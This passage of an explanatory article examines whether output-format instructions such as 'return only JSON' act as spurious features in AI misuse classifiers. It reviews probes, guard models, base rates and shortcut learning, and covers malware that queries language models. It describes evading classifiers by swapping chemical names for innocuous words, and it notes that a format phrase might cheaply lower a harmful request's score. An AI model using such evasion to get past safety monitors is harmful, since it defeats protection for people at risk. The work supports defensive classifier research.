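# Output-format instructions as confounding features in misuse classifiers

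## Misuse classifiers and instructions about the form of an answer

A misuse classifier is a model that predicts whether a request to an AI system, or the exchange that follows, is an attempt to do harm. Companies that offer large language models run these classifiers alongside the main model to block requests for help with, for example, a weapon or a break-in, or to pass them to a human reviewer.

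Many requests also include an output-format instruction, which specifies the form of the answer rather than its subject. Examples are "Output the code and nothing else" and "Return only JSON". JSON is a plain-text notation for named fields and their values that almost any program can read. These instructions usually reveal little about what the requester wants the answer for. But developers train most classifiers on labelled examples, and if a phrase was more common in either the harmful or the harmless examples, the classifier may have learned to react to the phrase itself. How much that would matter depends on how these classifiers work and who sends such instructions.

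### What a classifier reads, and how developers build one

Some classifiers check the request before the main model processes it, and others check the reply before it reaches the user. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison run in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, the testing firm Artificial Analysis explains that blocking a bad request early saves the cost of answering it, while checking the reply catches harmful answers to requests that looked innocent.

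A third arrangement, the exchange classifier, reads the reply together with the request. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic moved to it because attackers had beaten a pair of separate classifiers. They told the model to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words such as "food flavorings", which made the reply look innocent to a classifier that saw only the reply. Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the old pair in 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000. The choice of arrangement also determines how a format instruction can reach the classifier. A classifier that reads only replies never sees the words "return only JSON", but it does see their effect, a block of data with no prose around it.

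Misuse classifiers are usually built in one of three ways. One is the guard model, a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) for the task. *Defensive M2S* (2026) traces this approach to Llama Guard, which sorted requests and replies into six categories of harm, and lists many successors. One of them, WildGuard, classifies both the request and the reply, and also detects whether the reply is a refusal.

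The probe is much smaller. As a language model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that developers train on those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the simplest version as

f = (1/n) Σ w · x_j

where x_j is the activation vector of token j at one middle layer, n the number of tokens, and w a vector of weights that training sets. A logistic function then turns f, plus a constant, into a number between 0 and 1. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues put a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate language model.

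Because that formula uses an average, the effect of a short phrase depends on the length of the input. A three-word instruction can change the average a lot in a ten-word request but hardly at all in a long document. Harmful content can be diluted in the same way. The averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 99% of attacks inside very long inputs. Their better designs instead take the highest value over tokens or short windows of text. This prevents the rest of the input from diluting an attack, but presumably also means that a short phrase can largely determine the score wherever it appears.

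The remaining kind of classifier is a general-purpose language model that acts as a judge by following a written instruction, with no additional training. In the Google DeepMind tests by Kramár and colleagues, such a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the team's preferred probe each missed 8.58% of short attack requests. The judge wrongly flagged 14.09% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, while the probe wrongly flagged 6.71% and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), however, tested a probe trained on long agent sessions and found that language-model classifiers did better on isolated requests when few false alarms were allowed. Developers often combine the two in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and passes the rest to the language model. The Google DeepMind cascade did best when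 it sent about 8% of inputs to the language model, although the error bars were wide.

### Scores, thresholds and rare harm

Guard models and probes normally produce a score for each item, and the classifier flags items that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold generally raises both rates, though one may stay the same.

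To avoid committing to one threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. It is convenient but a poor guide to deployment, because most of the curve lies at false positive rates that no operator would accept. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explicitly cautions against taking such figures as a sign that its monitors are ready to screen real traffic.

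Recall at a fixed, low false positive rate is more informative. *ExpGuard* (2026) measures it at limits of 1% and 5% on material from finance, medicine and law. The choice of limit can change recall greatly. Aegis-Guard-D, one of the guard models compared, had a recall of 43.5% at the 1% limit and 75.4% at the 5% limit. Calculating a false positive rate requires harmless test items, so it can't be done with HarmBench, a popular collection that contains only harmful requests.

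Even 1% is far too high for most real traffic, because so little of it is harmful. The harmful share of the traffic a classifier receives is called the base rate. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, the base rate is 0.01%. A classifier with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 90 of the harmful requests and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

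In general, with base rate π, recall r and false positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Perfect recall would raise the 8% only to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, would raise it to 90%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection, the search for break-ins on a computer network. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor, and that a useful system may need a rate of around 1 in 100,000, which is perhaps unattainable.

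The problem is hard to see on benchmarks because they contain many harmful items. XSTest, one of the three sets that Artificial Analysis used, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. With the recall and false positive rate from the example, more than 99% of the flags on such a set would be correct.

A classifier's false positive rate also depends on the traffic it sees. Developers commonly set the threshold on WildChat, a public log of conversations with a chatbot. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flag 1% of harmless WildChat requests flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of requests from another public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, after the same filtering. The rate can also be lower on other traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the two refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. Their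 final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which is still 500 flags per million requests. Chat logs differ from one another in language, subject and phrasing, and traffic from software differs from all of them in form.

### Why software gives orders about form

Output-format instructions come in several kinds, and a single prompt often combines them.

| Kind | Example | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
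| Schema | "Answer in JSON with the fields name, date and amount" | The structure and the names of the parts |
| Exclusivity | "Output only the code" | That nothing stands beside the requested item |
| Length | "Use at most 40 words" | The size of the answer |
| Ban on explanation | "Do not explain your choice" | That the model leaves out its reasons |
| Delimiters | "Put the result between triple quotes" | Where the usable part starts and ends |

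This definition excludes rules about content, such as a keyword that the answer must include. *MulDimIF* (2025), a framework for testing whether models follow instructions, similarly distinguishes content constraints from format constraints, and notes that format constraints are often needed to process the output afterwards.

People give these instructions mainly because a program will process the reply. A friendly opening sentence doesn't bother a person who asked for a list of dates, but a program passes the reply to a parser, code that turns text into data, and a JSON parser will typically stop with an error at the word "Sure". *We Need Structured Output* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 51 professionals at one large technology company, most of them software engineers, and collected 134 cases in which they wanted to constrain a model's output. About 26% of the cases concerned a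 standard or custom format, 24% a choice from a fixed list, 16% valid JSON and 16% length (a case could fall into more than one category). People who used a model to label the sentiment of a text wanted only the word "Positive", because an explanation after it could cause errors in the code that read the label.

The best evidence of how common such instructions are in working software is *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025), which analysed 2,163 prompt templates from open-source GitHub projects with at least five stars and recent updates. A prompt template is a fixed text with blanks into which an application inserts its user's data. Of these templates, 39.7% specified an output format or style, and 35.7% set constraints. JSON was the most common format after ordinary text. Among the templates that specified JSON, 36% gave no further detail, 20% also named the fields, and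 44% named and described them. Nearly half of the constraints (46%) were exclusions, such as instructions to give no other text or explanation. These shares are approximate, because a language model did the labelling, with 86% precision on the sample that people checked, and because the 39.7% figure combines format with style.

Mao and colleagues also tested the effect of an exclusivity instruction. They took five templates that already described the desired JSON in full, filled each with three different inputs, and ran the 15 prompts through Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. A reply passed if it consisted of the JSON alone, so that a parser could read it directly. Llama 3 passed 40% of the time and GPT-4o 86.67%. The researchers then added one sentence, "Do not provide any other output text beyond the JSON string," and both models rose to 100%. Fifteen prompts is a small test, and both models are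 old by now, so the gain today may well be smaller. But the result explains why developers write the sentence, and templates tend to stay in use after the models they were written for are replaced.

Developers can also leave the format instruction out of the prompt, because several providers accept a schema as a separate parameter of the call to the model. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, recommend using such a parameter and list the lack of an enforced schema among nine common weaknesses in software that calls language models. Their detection tool reported that weakness in 43.6% of 692 open-source projects, and about 87% of its reports of the weakness were correct on a hand-labelled sample. Two applications with the same purpose can therefore look different to a classifier that reads only the prompt text, because one prompt may contain many instructions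 about JSON and the other none.

Safety software also uses output-format instructions. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for one family of guard models ends with an instruction to return only compact JSON, and NVIDIA's template for another guard model has a similar line. Malware that queries a language model needs clean output for the same reason other software does.

### Four requests and two errors

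Suppose one person asks a model to sort a shop's customer emails into orders, complaints and questions, and another asks for help tricking people into revealing their bank passwords. Each request can come with or without the instruction "return only JSON", which gives a table with four cells, each containing the correct label.

| Request | No format instruction | With "return only JSON" |
|---|---|---|
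| Sort a shop's customer emails | Harmless | Harmless |
| Help to steal bank passwords | Harmful | Harmful |

The label changes from row to row and stays the same along each row. A classifier that responds to what the requester wants should give both requests in a row about the same score, and a gap between them measures its reaction to form. (Comparing all four scores over many such sets of requests is a factorial test.)

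If the instruction raises scores, the email-sorting request with "return only JSON" may cross the threshold, and the classifier will flag a harmless developer. If it lowers scores, the password request may fall below the threshold because it looks like ordinary software traffic. A test set of only harmful requests will miss the first error, since higher scores look like better recall, and a set of only harmless requests will miss the second, since lower scores look like a lower false positive rate.

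An overall false positive rate can hide the first error as well. In the example of a million requests, if 50,000 carry a format instruction and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of those, then 5% of the traffic produces 500 false alarms, half of the total. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but the developers behind those requests get false alarms about 19 times as often as everyone else. A chat user could rephrase a flagged request, but an application sends the same template repeatedly, so a flag that the template causes will probably recur.

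Operators have reason to fear false alarms more than misses. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, though they gave a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half the weight of a miss. Existing guard models often err toward blocking. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them and found that the ShieldGemma series and LlamaGuard-2 had false positive rates far above their rates of missed harm at every stage tested. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a post on a personal blog, collects user reports of the cyber-risk classifier in OpenAI's coding tool Codex interrupting legitimate work. Neither *TRACE* nor the blog post isolates the effect of format. The post's clearest case, in which a faulty update treated routine uploads of code to private repositories as data theft, concerns the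 agent's actions rather than the form of an answer.

The second error draws fewer complaints because the people who benefit from it won't report it. It would also be easy to exploit. Disguising a request usually makes the model's answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two known attacks to a set of hard science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one and to 32% under the other. Adding "return only JSON" takes three words and probably harms the answer much less.

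## Spurious correlation, shortcut and confound

If adding "return only JSON" to the email-sorting request raises a classifier's score for it, the cause is usually in the classifier's training data. Writers often use three terms for this problem interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. A spurious correlation is a pattern in data, a shortcut is something a trained model does, and a confound has a particular causal structure.

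### One phrase in ten thousand requests

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 10,000 requests, and 2,050 of them contain "return only JSON". Of these, 1,901 (93%) are harmful, compared with 2,949 (37%) of the other 7,950. The phrase is correlated with the label, but the correlation is spurious because the phrase is not part of what "harmful" means. The developer can find this correlation by counting requests before training the model.

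A correlation becomes a shortcut only when a trained model uses it to decide. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. Developers usually split one collection at random into training and test examples, so a classifier that relies on "return only JSON" will likewise look good on its own test set. Two models trained on the same 10,000 requests may differ in whether they react to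 the phrase, so counting the phrase in the training data can't show whether a particular model uses it. To find out, someone has to change the phrase and check whether the model's score changes.

The confound concerns where the correlation came from. Say that half of the 10,000 requests came from a script that generates attack prompts, and half from a public chat log. In the script's half, 95% of requests are harmful and 40% contain the phrase. In the log's half, 2% are harmful and 1% contain it. The source therefore influences both the format and the label, and neither influences the other. Causal diagrams show this as

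X ← Z → Y

where Z is the source, X the text and Y the label. Statisticians call the common cause Z the confounder, and the format instruction, which is tied to the label only through Z, is the confound. The correlation disappears within each source: 95% of the script's requests are harmful with or without the phrase, and so are 2% of the log's.

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, formally defined this problem for text classifiers, using medical notes from two sources. Notes from one recorded drug abuse in 41.1% of cases and notes from the other in 19.8%, probably because of how researchers had sampled them and not because the patients differed that much. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, split the resulting prediction into two steps. If X′ is the part of the text that does not depend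 on the label, then

P(Y | X′) = Σ P(Y | Z) · P(Z | X′)

with the sum running over the sources. A model can infer the source from the text and then apply that source's share of harmful requests. In the example, the phrase makes it 97.6% likely that a request came from the script, and 97.6% of 95%, plus 2.4% of 2%, gives the 93% above. The model has learned nothing about harm. Geirhos and colleagues describe a real case in which a model seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and each hospital had its own rate of pneumonia.

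Such a model makes errors when the share of positive labels in each source changes. Tan and colleagues study this shift when the sources themselves stay the same. A misuse classifier is in a worse position, because live traffic comes from none of its training sources. A developer's application that sends "return only JSON" has nothing to do with the script, but the classifier has learned to treat the phrase as a sign of the script.

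In the worst case, each label comes from only one source, leaving nothing to compare within a source. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) examined a collection with 16 gene labels, each from exactly one study. Knowing the study removed 69% of the uncertainty about the label. A classifier trained on harmful requests from one dataset and harmless requests from another has the same defect, but in its training data the dataset fully determines the label.

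A spurious correlation can also arise from selection, without a common cause. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes selection as admitting an example to the data only if it meets a condition that depends on both the feature and the label. For example, a developer might keep only the harmful requests that a model answered. If the model refused harmful requests less often when they asked for JSON, requests for JSON would be overrepresented among the harmful examples, even if all of those examples came from one source.

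### How the data could produce the shortcut

The argument that misuse classifiers will learn to react to format has four premises:

1. Harmful and harmless training examples come from different sources.
2. The sources differ in format.
3. Training rewards the use of any feature that lowers the error.
4. Nothing in the data penalises the use of format.

If all four hold, the classifier will probably learn a format shortcut. A developer can check three of them by counting, before any training. The other, about what training rewards, depends on how networks learn.

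It is hard to collect harmful and harmless requests from a single source. A developer could ask people to label a random sample of one log, but at a base rate of 0.01%, a sample of 100,000 requests would contain only about ten harmful ones. Using a single source also doesn't guarantee that a dataset is free of spurious correlations. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) studied a task in which a model must decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). Crowd workers built SNLI, a popular dataset for this task, by reading photo captions and writing a second sentence for each of the three labels, so the examples for every label came from the same people and captions. A classifier given only the second sentence should do no better than always guessing the most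 common label, which is right 34.3% of the time. A simple classifier that used single words and word pairs from that sentence was right 67.0% of the time. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied texts, it was right about 53% of the time, against a baseline of about 35%.

The workers often wrote contradictions by adding words such as "nobody" or "no", and neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a reason. Some of these habits probably came from the one example in their instructions. Sentence length also helped predict the label, since half of the sentences with 12 or more tokens were neutral. By analogy, a person who writes harmful requests in the morning and harmless ones in the afternoon may in effect be two sources.

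*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the experiment with second sentences written by language models, and classifiers could again often predict the label from the second sentence alone. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human-written ones, so the models may have similar habits of wording. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were still the main signs of a contradiction in SNLI for a model that saw only the second sentence.

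The difference in format between sources doesn't have to be large. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, model a biased writer who starts from balanced examples but, whenever a certain feature appears with the label 0, discards the example with probability r and draws another. Among the examples with that feature, the share with the label 1 is then

1 / (2 − r)

instead of one half. With r = 0.2 it is 55.6%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring it back to 50%, and only makes the deviation easier to detect. With 100 examples it lies 1.1 standard errors from one half, which could easily be chance, and with 10,000 it lies 11 away. When Gardner and colleagues applied this test to SNLI, even ordinary words such as "for" and "to" turned out to be tied to a label. A model trained on SNLI had picked such ties up. Given a single word and nothing else, it assigned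 the associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability if the word's tie was strong than if it was weak. One-word inputs are very unnatural, however, so the effect on real sentences could be much smaller.

### What training rewards

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. In the example of 10,000 requests, a model that used only the presence of the phrase would have a loss about a sixth lower than one that used no information about the request. Minimising the loss therefore leads the model to rely on the phrase, at least while it has no more predictive feature to use.

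Content may already separate harmful requests, such as those for help with stealing bank passwords, from harmless ones. An output-format phrase then can't add any correct answers, but a classifier may still rely on it. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to prefer simple features to complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on artificial data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. In one test with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, scrambling the simple feature reduced the network's AUROC from 1.0 to 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing, while scrambling all the complex features left it at 1.0.

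Cross-entropy loss is a further reason, because it never quite reaches zero. It keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in answers that are already correct, so a second feature can still reduce it after the first has classified every example correctly. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) found that models trained in the standard way relied on shortcuts even when another feature fully determined the label, and attributed this to training that favors larger margins.

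These results may not apply directly to misuse classifiers. Guard models and probes build on a language model that already represents the subjects of texts, so they may detect a harmful subject about as easily as a phrase about JSON. The amount of training data also matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a learner uses a complex feature only if it shortens the description of the data enough to offset the feature's own complexity. The theory predicts that learners move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, and networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark did so.

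### What training penalises

Relying on "return only JSON" hurts a classifier's accuracy only when the phrase suggests the wrong label. In the example, that happens on 149 harmless requests, while the phrase helps on 1,901 harmful ones. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined a similar imbalance in MultiNLI. A model could do well on that dataset by using the rule that a second sentence follows from the first if it contains no new words. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". The training data had 2,158 examples that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it, and a different simple rule about negation could explain 133 of the 261.

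To test whether models used the rule, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. The rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the wrong answer for half of them. They trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best available. All four did well on the ordinary test set and were nearly perfect on HANS where the rules worked. Where the rules failed, accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, although other tests had shown that it could tell the two apart. This makes it less likely that a pretrained model will use information about content just because it has that information.

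However, HANS may overstate the problem. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, found that a larger model, RoBERTa-large, got 56.2% of the difficult HANS cases right, against 12.9% for a BERT model. On ordinary MultiNLI pairs where the word-overlap rule also fails, RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% and the BERT model 82.5%. HANS contains constructions that are rare in the training data, so a low score partly reflects unfamiliar grammar. An artificial test of format could be similarly misleading if its requests were unlike those in the classifier's training data.

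Training penalises a classifier for relying on format when the data contain enough matched negatives, which are harmless examples with the same form as harmful ones. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set, and most of the models then did very well on HANS. But the benefit did not always extend to sentence types left out of the added examples. BERT got 0% on one type of passive sentence, probably because the added passives all had the opposite label and it learned a new shortcut from them. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting examples can also create a shortcut. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other labels.

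The closest precedent in purpose to misuse detection is a classifier for toxic comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. If about a tenth of the comments were toxic, as in their test set, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The model could in principle have learned to use context, but Dixon and colleagues explain that too few examples penalized it for failing to do so.

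They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words, matched for length because toxic comments tended to be short. To measure the bias, they added up the absolute differences between each identity term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The sum fell from 74.13 to 52.94, so most of the disparity remained. Adding the same number of random passages did not help (77.72), so the improvement came from the choice of examples and not from the extra data. The matched passages hardly changed the AUROC on ordinary comments, which went from 0.960 to 0.959.

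### A detector that learned its prompts

Detectors of AI-written text nearly meet all four premises. Their developers typically collect human answers from the web and generate the machine answers with only one or a few prompts, so the wording of those prompts affects every machine-written example. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a detector had learned traces of the prompts instead of general signs of machine writing.

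Researchers used a language model to search for extra instructions that would make ChatGPT's answers pass as human. In each round, the model listed the differences between ChatGPT's answers and human ones and turned each difference into an instruction. The search kept the instructions that best evaded the detector. These included requests for wit, jargon and "structured and organized answers", which affect the style and form of the answer but leave the question unchanged. On answers from one version of ChatGPT, the detector's AUROC fell from 98% to 62% on one dataset, from 86% to 64% on a second and from 92% to 45% on a third.

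This drop alone doesn't prove that the detector relied on the prompts. A method that measures how predictable a text is, and was never trained on those answers, fell even more on the first dataset, from 97% to 56%, so the instructions had evidently also removed some general signs of machine writing. On an earlier version of ChatGPT, that method mostly fell less than the detector, which fits the idea that the detector relied on the prompts, but the pattern was not consistent.

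Retraining gives stronger evidence. Park and colleagues trained more detectors on equal amounts of data, using machine answers from the ordinary prompt, the new prompt or both. They then measured the average probability of human authorship that each detector gave to machine-written text. A lower average is better.

| Machine answers in the added training data | Score on ordinary-prompt answers | Score on new-prompt answers |
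|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt only | 0.86% | 8.73% |
| New prompt only | 9.44% | 9.13% |
| Both | 0.43% | 0.44% |

The detector trained on answers from both prompts did best on both kinds of answer, although it had seen no more text than the others. Presumably it could not rely on the traces of either prompt because they conflicted. A misuse classifier that reads replies faces much the same problem, since an instruction that was common in one class of its training data will have shaped the replies in that class.

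### Which features a classifier should ignore

Calling a correlation spurious assumes that the feature should not matter, and theorists disagree about when that is true. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, arguing that no single feature in a test of language understanding should carry any information about the label, because context can reverse the meaning of any word. On this view, the link between "amazing" and positive film reviews is spurious, and so are links between harm and either "return only JSON" or the word "malware". Gardner and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately should use "amazing". The operator of a misuse classifier likewise only wants to sort requests accurately, so the Gardner standard is too strict here, although the same authors' account of biased data collection still applies.

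Veitch and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the feature changed and everything else stayed the same. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the text as it would have been had Z been z. If Z is the presence of "return only JSON", this requires equal scores along each row of the four-cell table of email and password requests.

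Ordinary data contain only one version of each request, so they can't directly show whether a classifier is invariant to format. But invariance has consequences that can be tested on such data, and these depend on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. If the label causes the text, as when a developer tells a writer to produce a harmful request, an invariant classifier's scores must be independent of format among the harmful requests and, separately, among the harmless ones. If the text causes the label, as when an annotator judges a finished request, and a common cause links format and label, the scores must be independent of format overall. The two requirements usually conflict. Where harmful requests contain the format phrase more often, an accurate classifier will give requests with the phrase higher scores on average, even if the phrase has no effect on its scores.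 In an experiment with product reviews where the label caused the text, enforcing the wrong requirement, overall independence, made the model more sensitive to the feature it was not supposed to use.

Veitch and colleagues note that an invariant predictor cannot use any part of the text that the feature influences, even a part that would be useful everywhere. For instance, a JSON schema can include fields named "victim" and "password", and a classifier that ignored the whole format instruction would miss those names.

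Gardner's criterion can be checked by counting, but Veitch's can't. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to show that neither criterion implies the other. If people who write about pizza tend to be pleased, "pizza" predicts a positive review, even though replacing it with "sushi" would not change the verdict. If "not" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, it predicts nothing by itself, even though adding it reverses the verdict. Comparing how often "return only JSON" appears in harmful and harmless data therefore can't establish whether the phrase matters. Eisenstein concludes that domain knowledge is needed, and that the correlations most worth removing are those where changing the feature would not change the correct label.

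Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to describe how a feature relates to a label. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example with the feature would lose its label if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with neither the feature nor the label would produce the label. A film title in a review scores low on both, so it is irrelevant to the label. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, because a reader needs it to decide on the label but can't decide from that word alone.

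The distinction affects which remedies work. Joshi and colleagues compared an irrelevant feature, "!!", with word overlap, which is necessary but insufficient for predicting the label. They added "!!" to a quarter of their training examples, 90% of which had the same label. Once they balanced the labels, a model trained only on examples with "!!" did about equally well on examples without it. A model trained only on balanced examples with high word overlap did badly on those with low overlap. Erasing "!!" from a model's internal representation did little harm, while erasing word overlap made the model much less accurate.

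In the four-cell table, "return only JSON" behaves like "!!", since neither adding nor removing it changes a label. Other instructions about form may be closer to "not". For example, "Output only the code" can turn a question about how a kind of malware works into a request for a working program, though the same words are harmless in most programming requests. Both probabilities also assume that the correct label is known, but the label can depend on what the requester intends, which an operator often can't tell. If attackers asked for bare JSON more often than other users, the phrase would be evidence of intention, even though deleting it wouldn't change what the requester intends.

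## When a format instruction is evidence of misuse

Some attackers need bare output. In 2025 security researchers began to report malware that queries a language model while running on a victim's computer and then executes the reply. Like other software, such malware needs replies without surrounding prose, so its prompts tend to ask for only code or commands. The format instruction here results from the attack itself rather than from how someone assembled a dataset, which is the best argument against calling every link between format and harm spurious.

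### Malware that executes a model's replies

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes two early examples that the group identified in June 2025. PROMPTFLUX is a Windows script that periodically requested new code from Gemini, Google's language model, to help it evade antivirus software. The prompt, which the group called "highly specific and machine-parsable", included an instruction to output only the code. The malware's author had switched off the function that would have replaced the script's own code, and the samples could not compromise a victim's device.

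The other, PROMPTSTEAL, is better known as LAMEHUG, the name given by Ukraine's computer emergency response team. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen query a language model in live operations. LAMEHUG posed as an image generator while it prompted an open model for one-line Windows commands to collect system information and copy documents. One of its two prompts ended with "Return only commands, without markdown", and the other was almost identical in form. Markdown is a notation that would have put extra symbols around the commands. The malware ran whatever the model returned and sent the results to the attackers.

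The Ukrainian team published its findings on 17 July 2025, according to *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* by Wiz, a cloud security company. Wiz was not impressed by LAMEHUG or by two other attacks that relied on AI that summer. The generated code varied from run to run and seems to have failed in some cases, partly because models refused. The attackers could have generated the code in advance, tested it and put it in the malware.

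Newer malware also needs replies that a program can use. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, which asked Gemini for complete C# programs. Some of its prompts ruled out additional classes or methods. GTIG thinks that one person or a small team was still testing the idea. The May 2026 edition covers PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that the security company ESET first identified. It sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and gets back JSON that specifies the next tap or swipe. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which can ask up to four commercial models to vote on its next action from a limited set of choices. Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos had no confirmation that anyone had deployed it, and they never saw the whole process run because the public version contained placeholder keys.

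### Searching files for prompts

Security researchers already use embedded prompts to find malware. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro present a search by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne. The team reasoned that malware that uses a language model usually has to contain its prompts and its API keys, the credentials that let a program call a commercial model. They searched for the patterns of such keys in a year of files on VirusTotal, which scans files people submit. They found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys, but most of these were leaks with no malicious purpose, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*.

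The team also searched for text structured like a prompt and had language-model classifiers judge whether its purpose was malicious. This led them to MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware of this kind, which used GPT-4 to write ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control. Nothing suggests anyone deployed it, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for security testing (The Hacker News, 2025).

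This search selected candidate texts by their form, then narrowed them by their content. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a toolkit that combines evidence similarly. One of its filters looks for tool-call syntax, the structured text a model uses to operate other software, but selects a file only if it also contains terms for offensive capabilities. The toolkit puts a file with only traces of AI in the lowest of three tiers, which establishes only that the traces are present.

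A person who examines a file can also see what the program does with the reply, information that a misuse classifier at the model's provider usually lacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that HONESTCUE's prompt would probably not look malicious to anyone who did not know about the malware around it.

These discoveries show that some attackers use format instructions, but they are weak evidence of how well such instructions distinguish attackers from other users. SentinelLABS searched for recognisable prompts, so it would tend to miss malware without them. None of these researchers reports how often harmless software uses the same phrases. The malware also seems to be rare. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) found that only 12 of 405 malware samples with some connection to AI had appeared on computers running endpoint protection from her employer, Palo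 Alto Networks. About 97% existed only on VirusTotal and in sandboxes, which are isolated test systems. The count covers one company's customers, and some of the samples only imitated an AI brand.

### How much a phrase should change the odds

The strength of a phrase as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the share of harmful requests that contain it divided by the share of harmless requests that do. Suppose that "return only JSON" appears in 40% of harmful live requests and 20% of harmless ones. The ratio is 2, and

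odds after seeing the phrase = odds before × likelihood ratio

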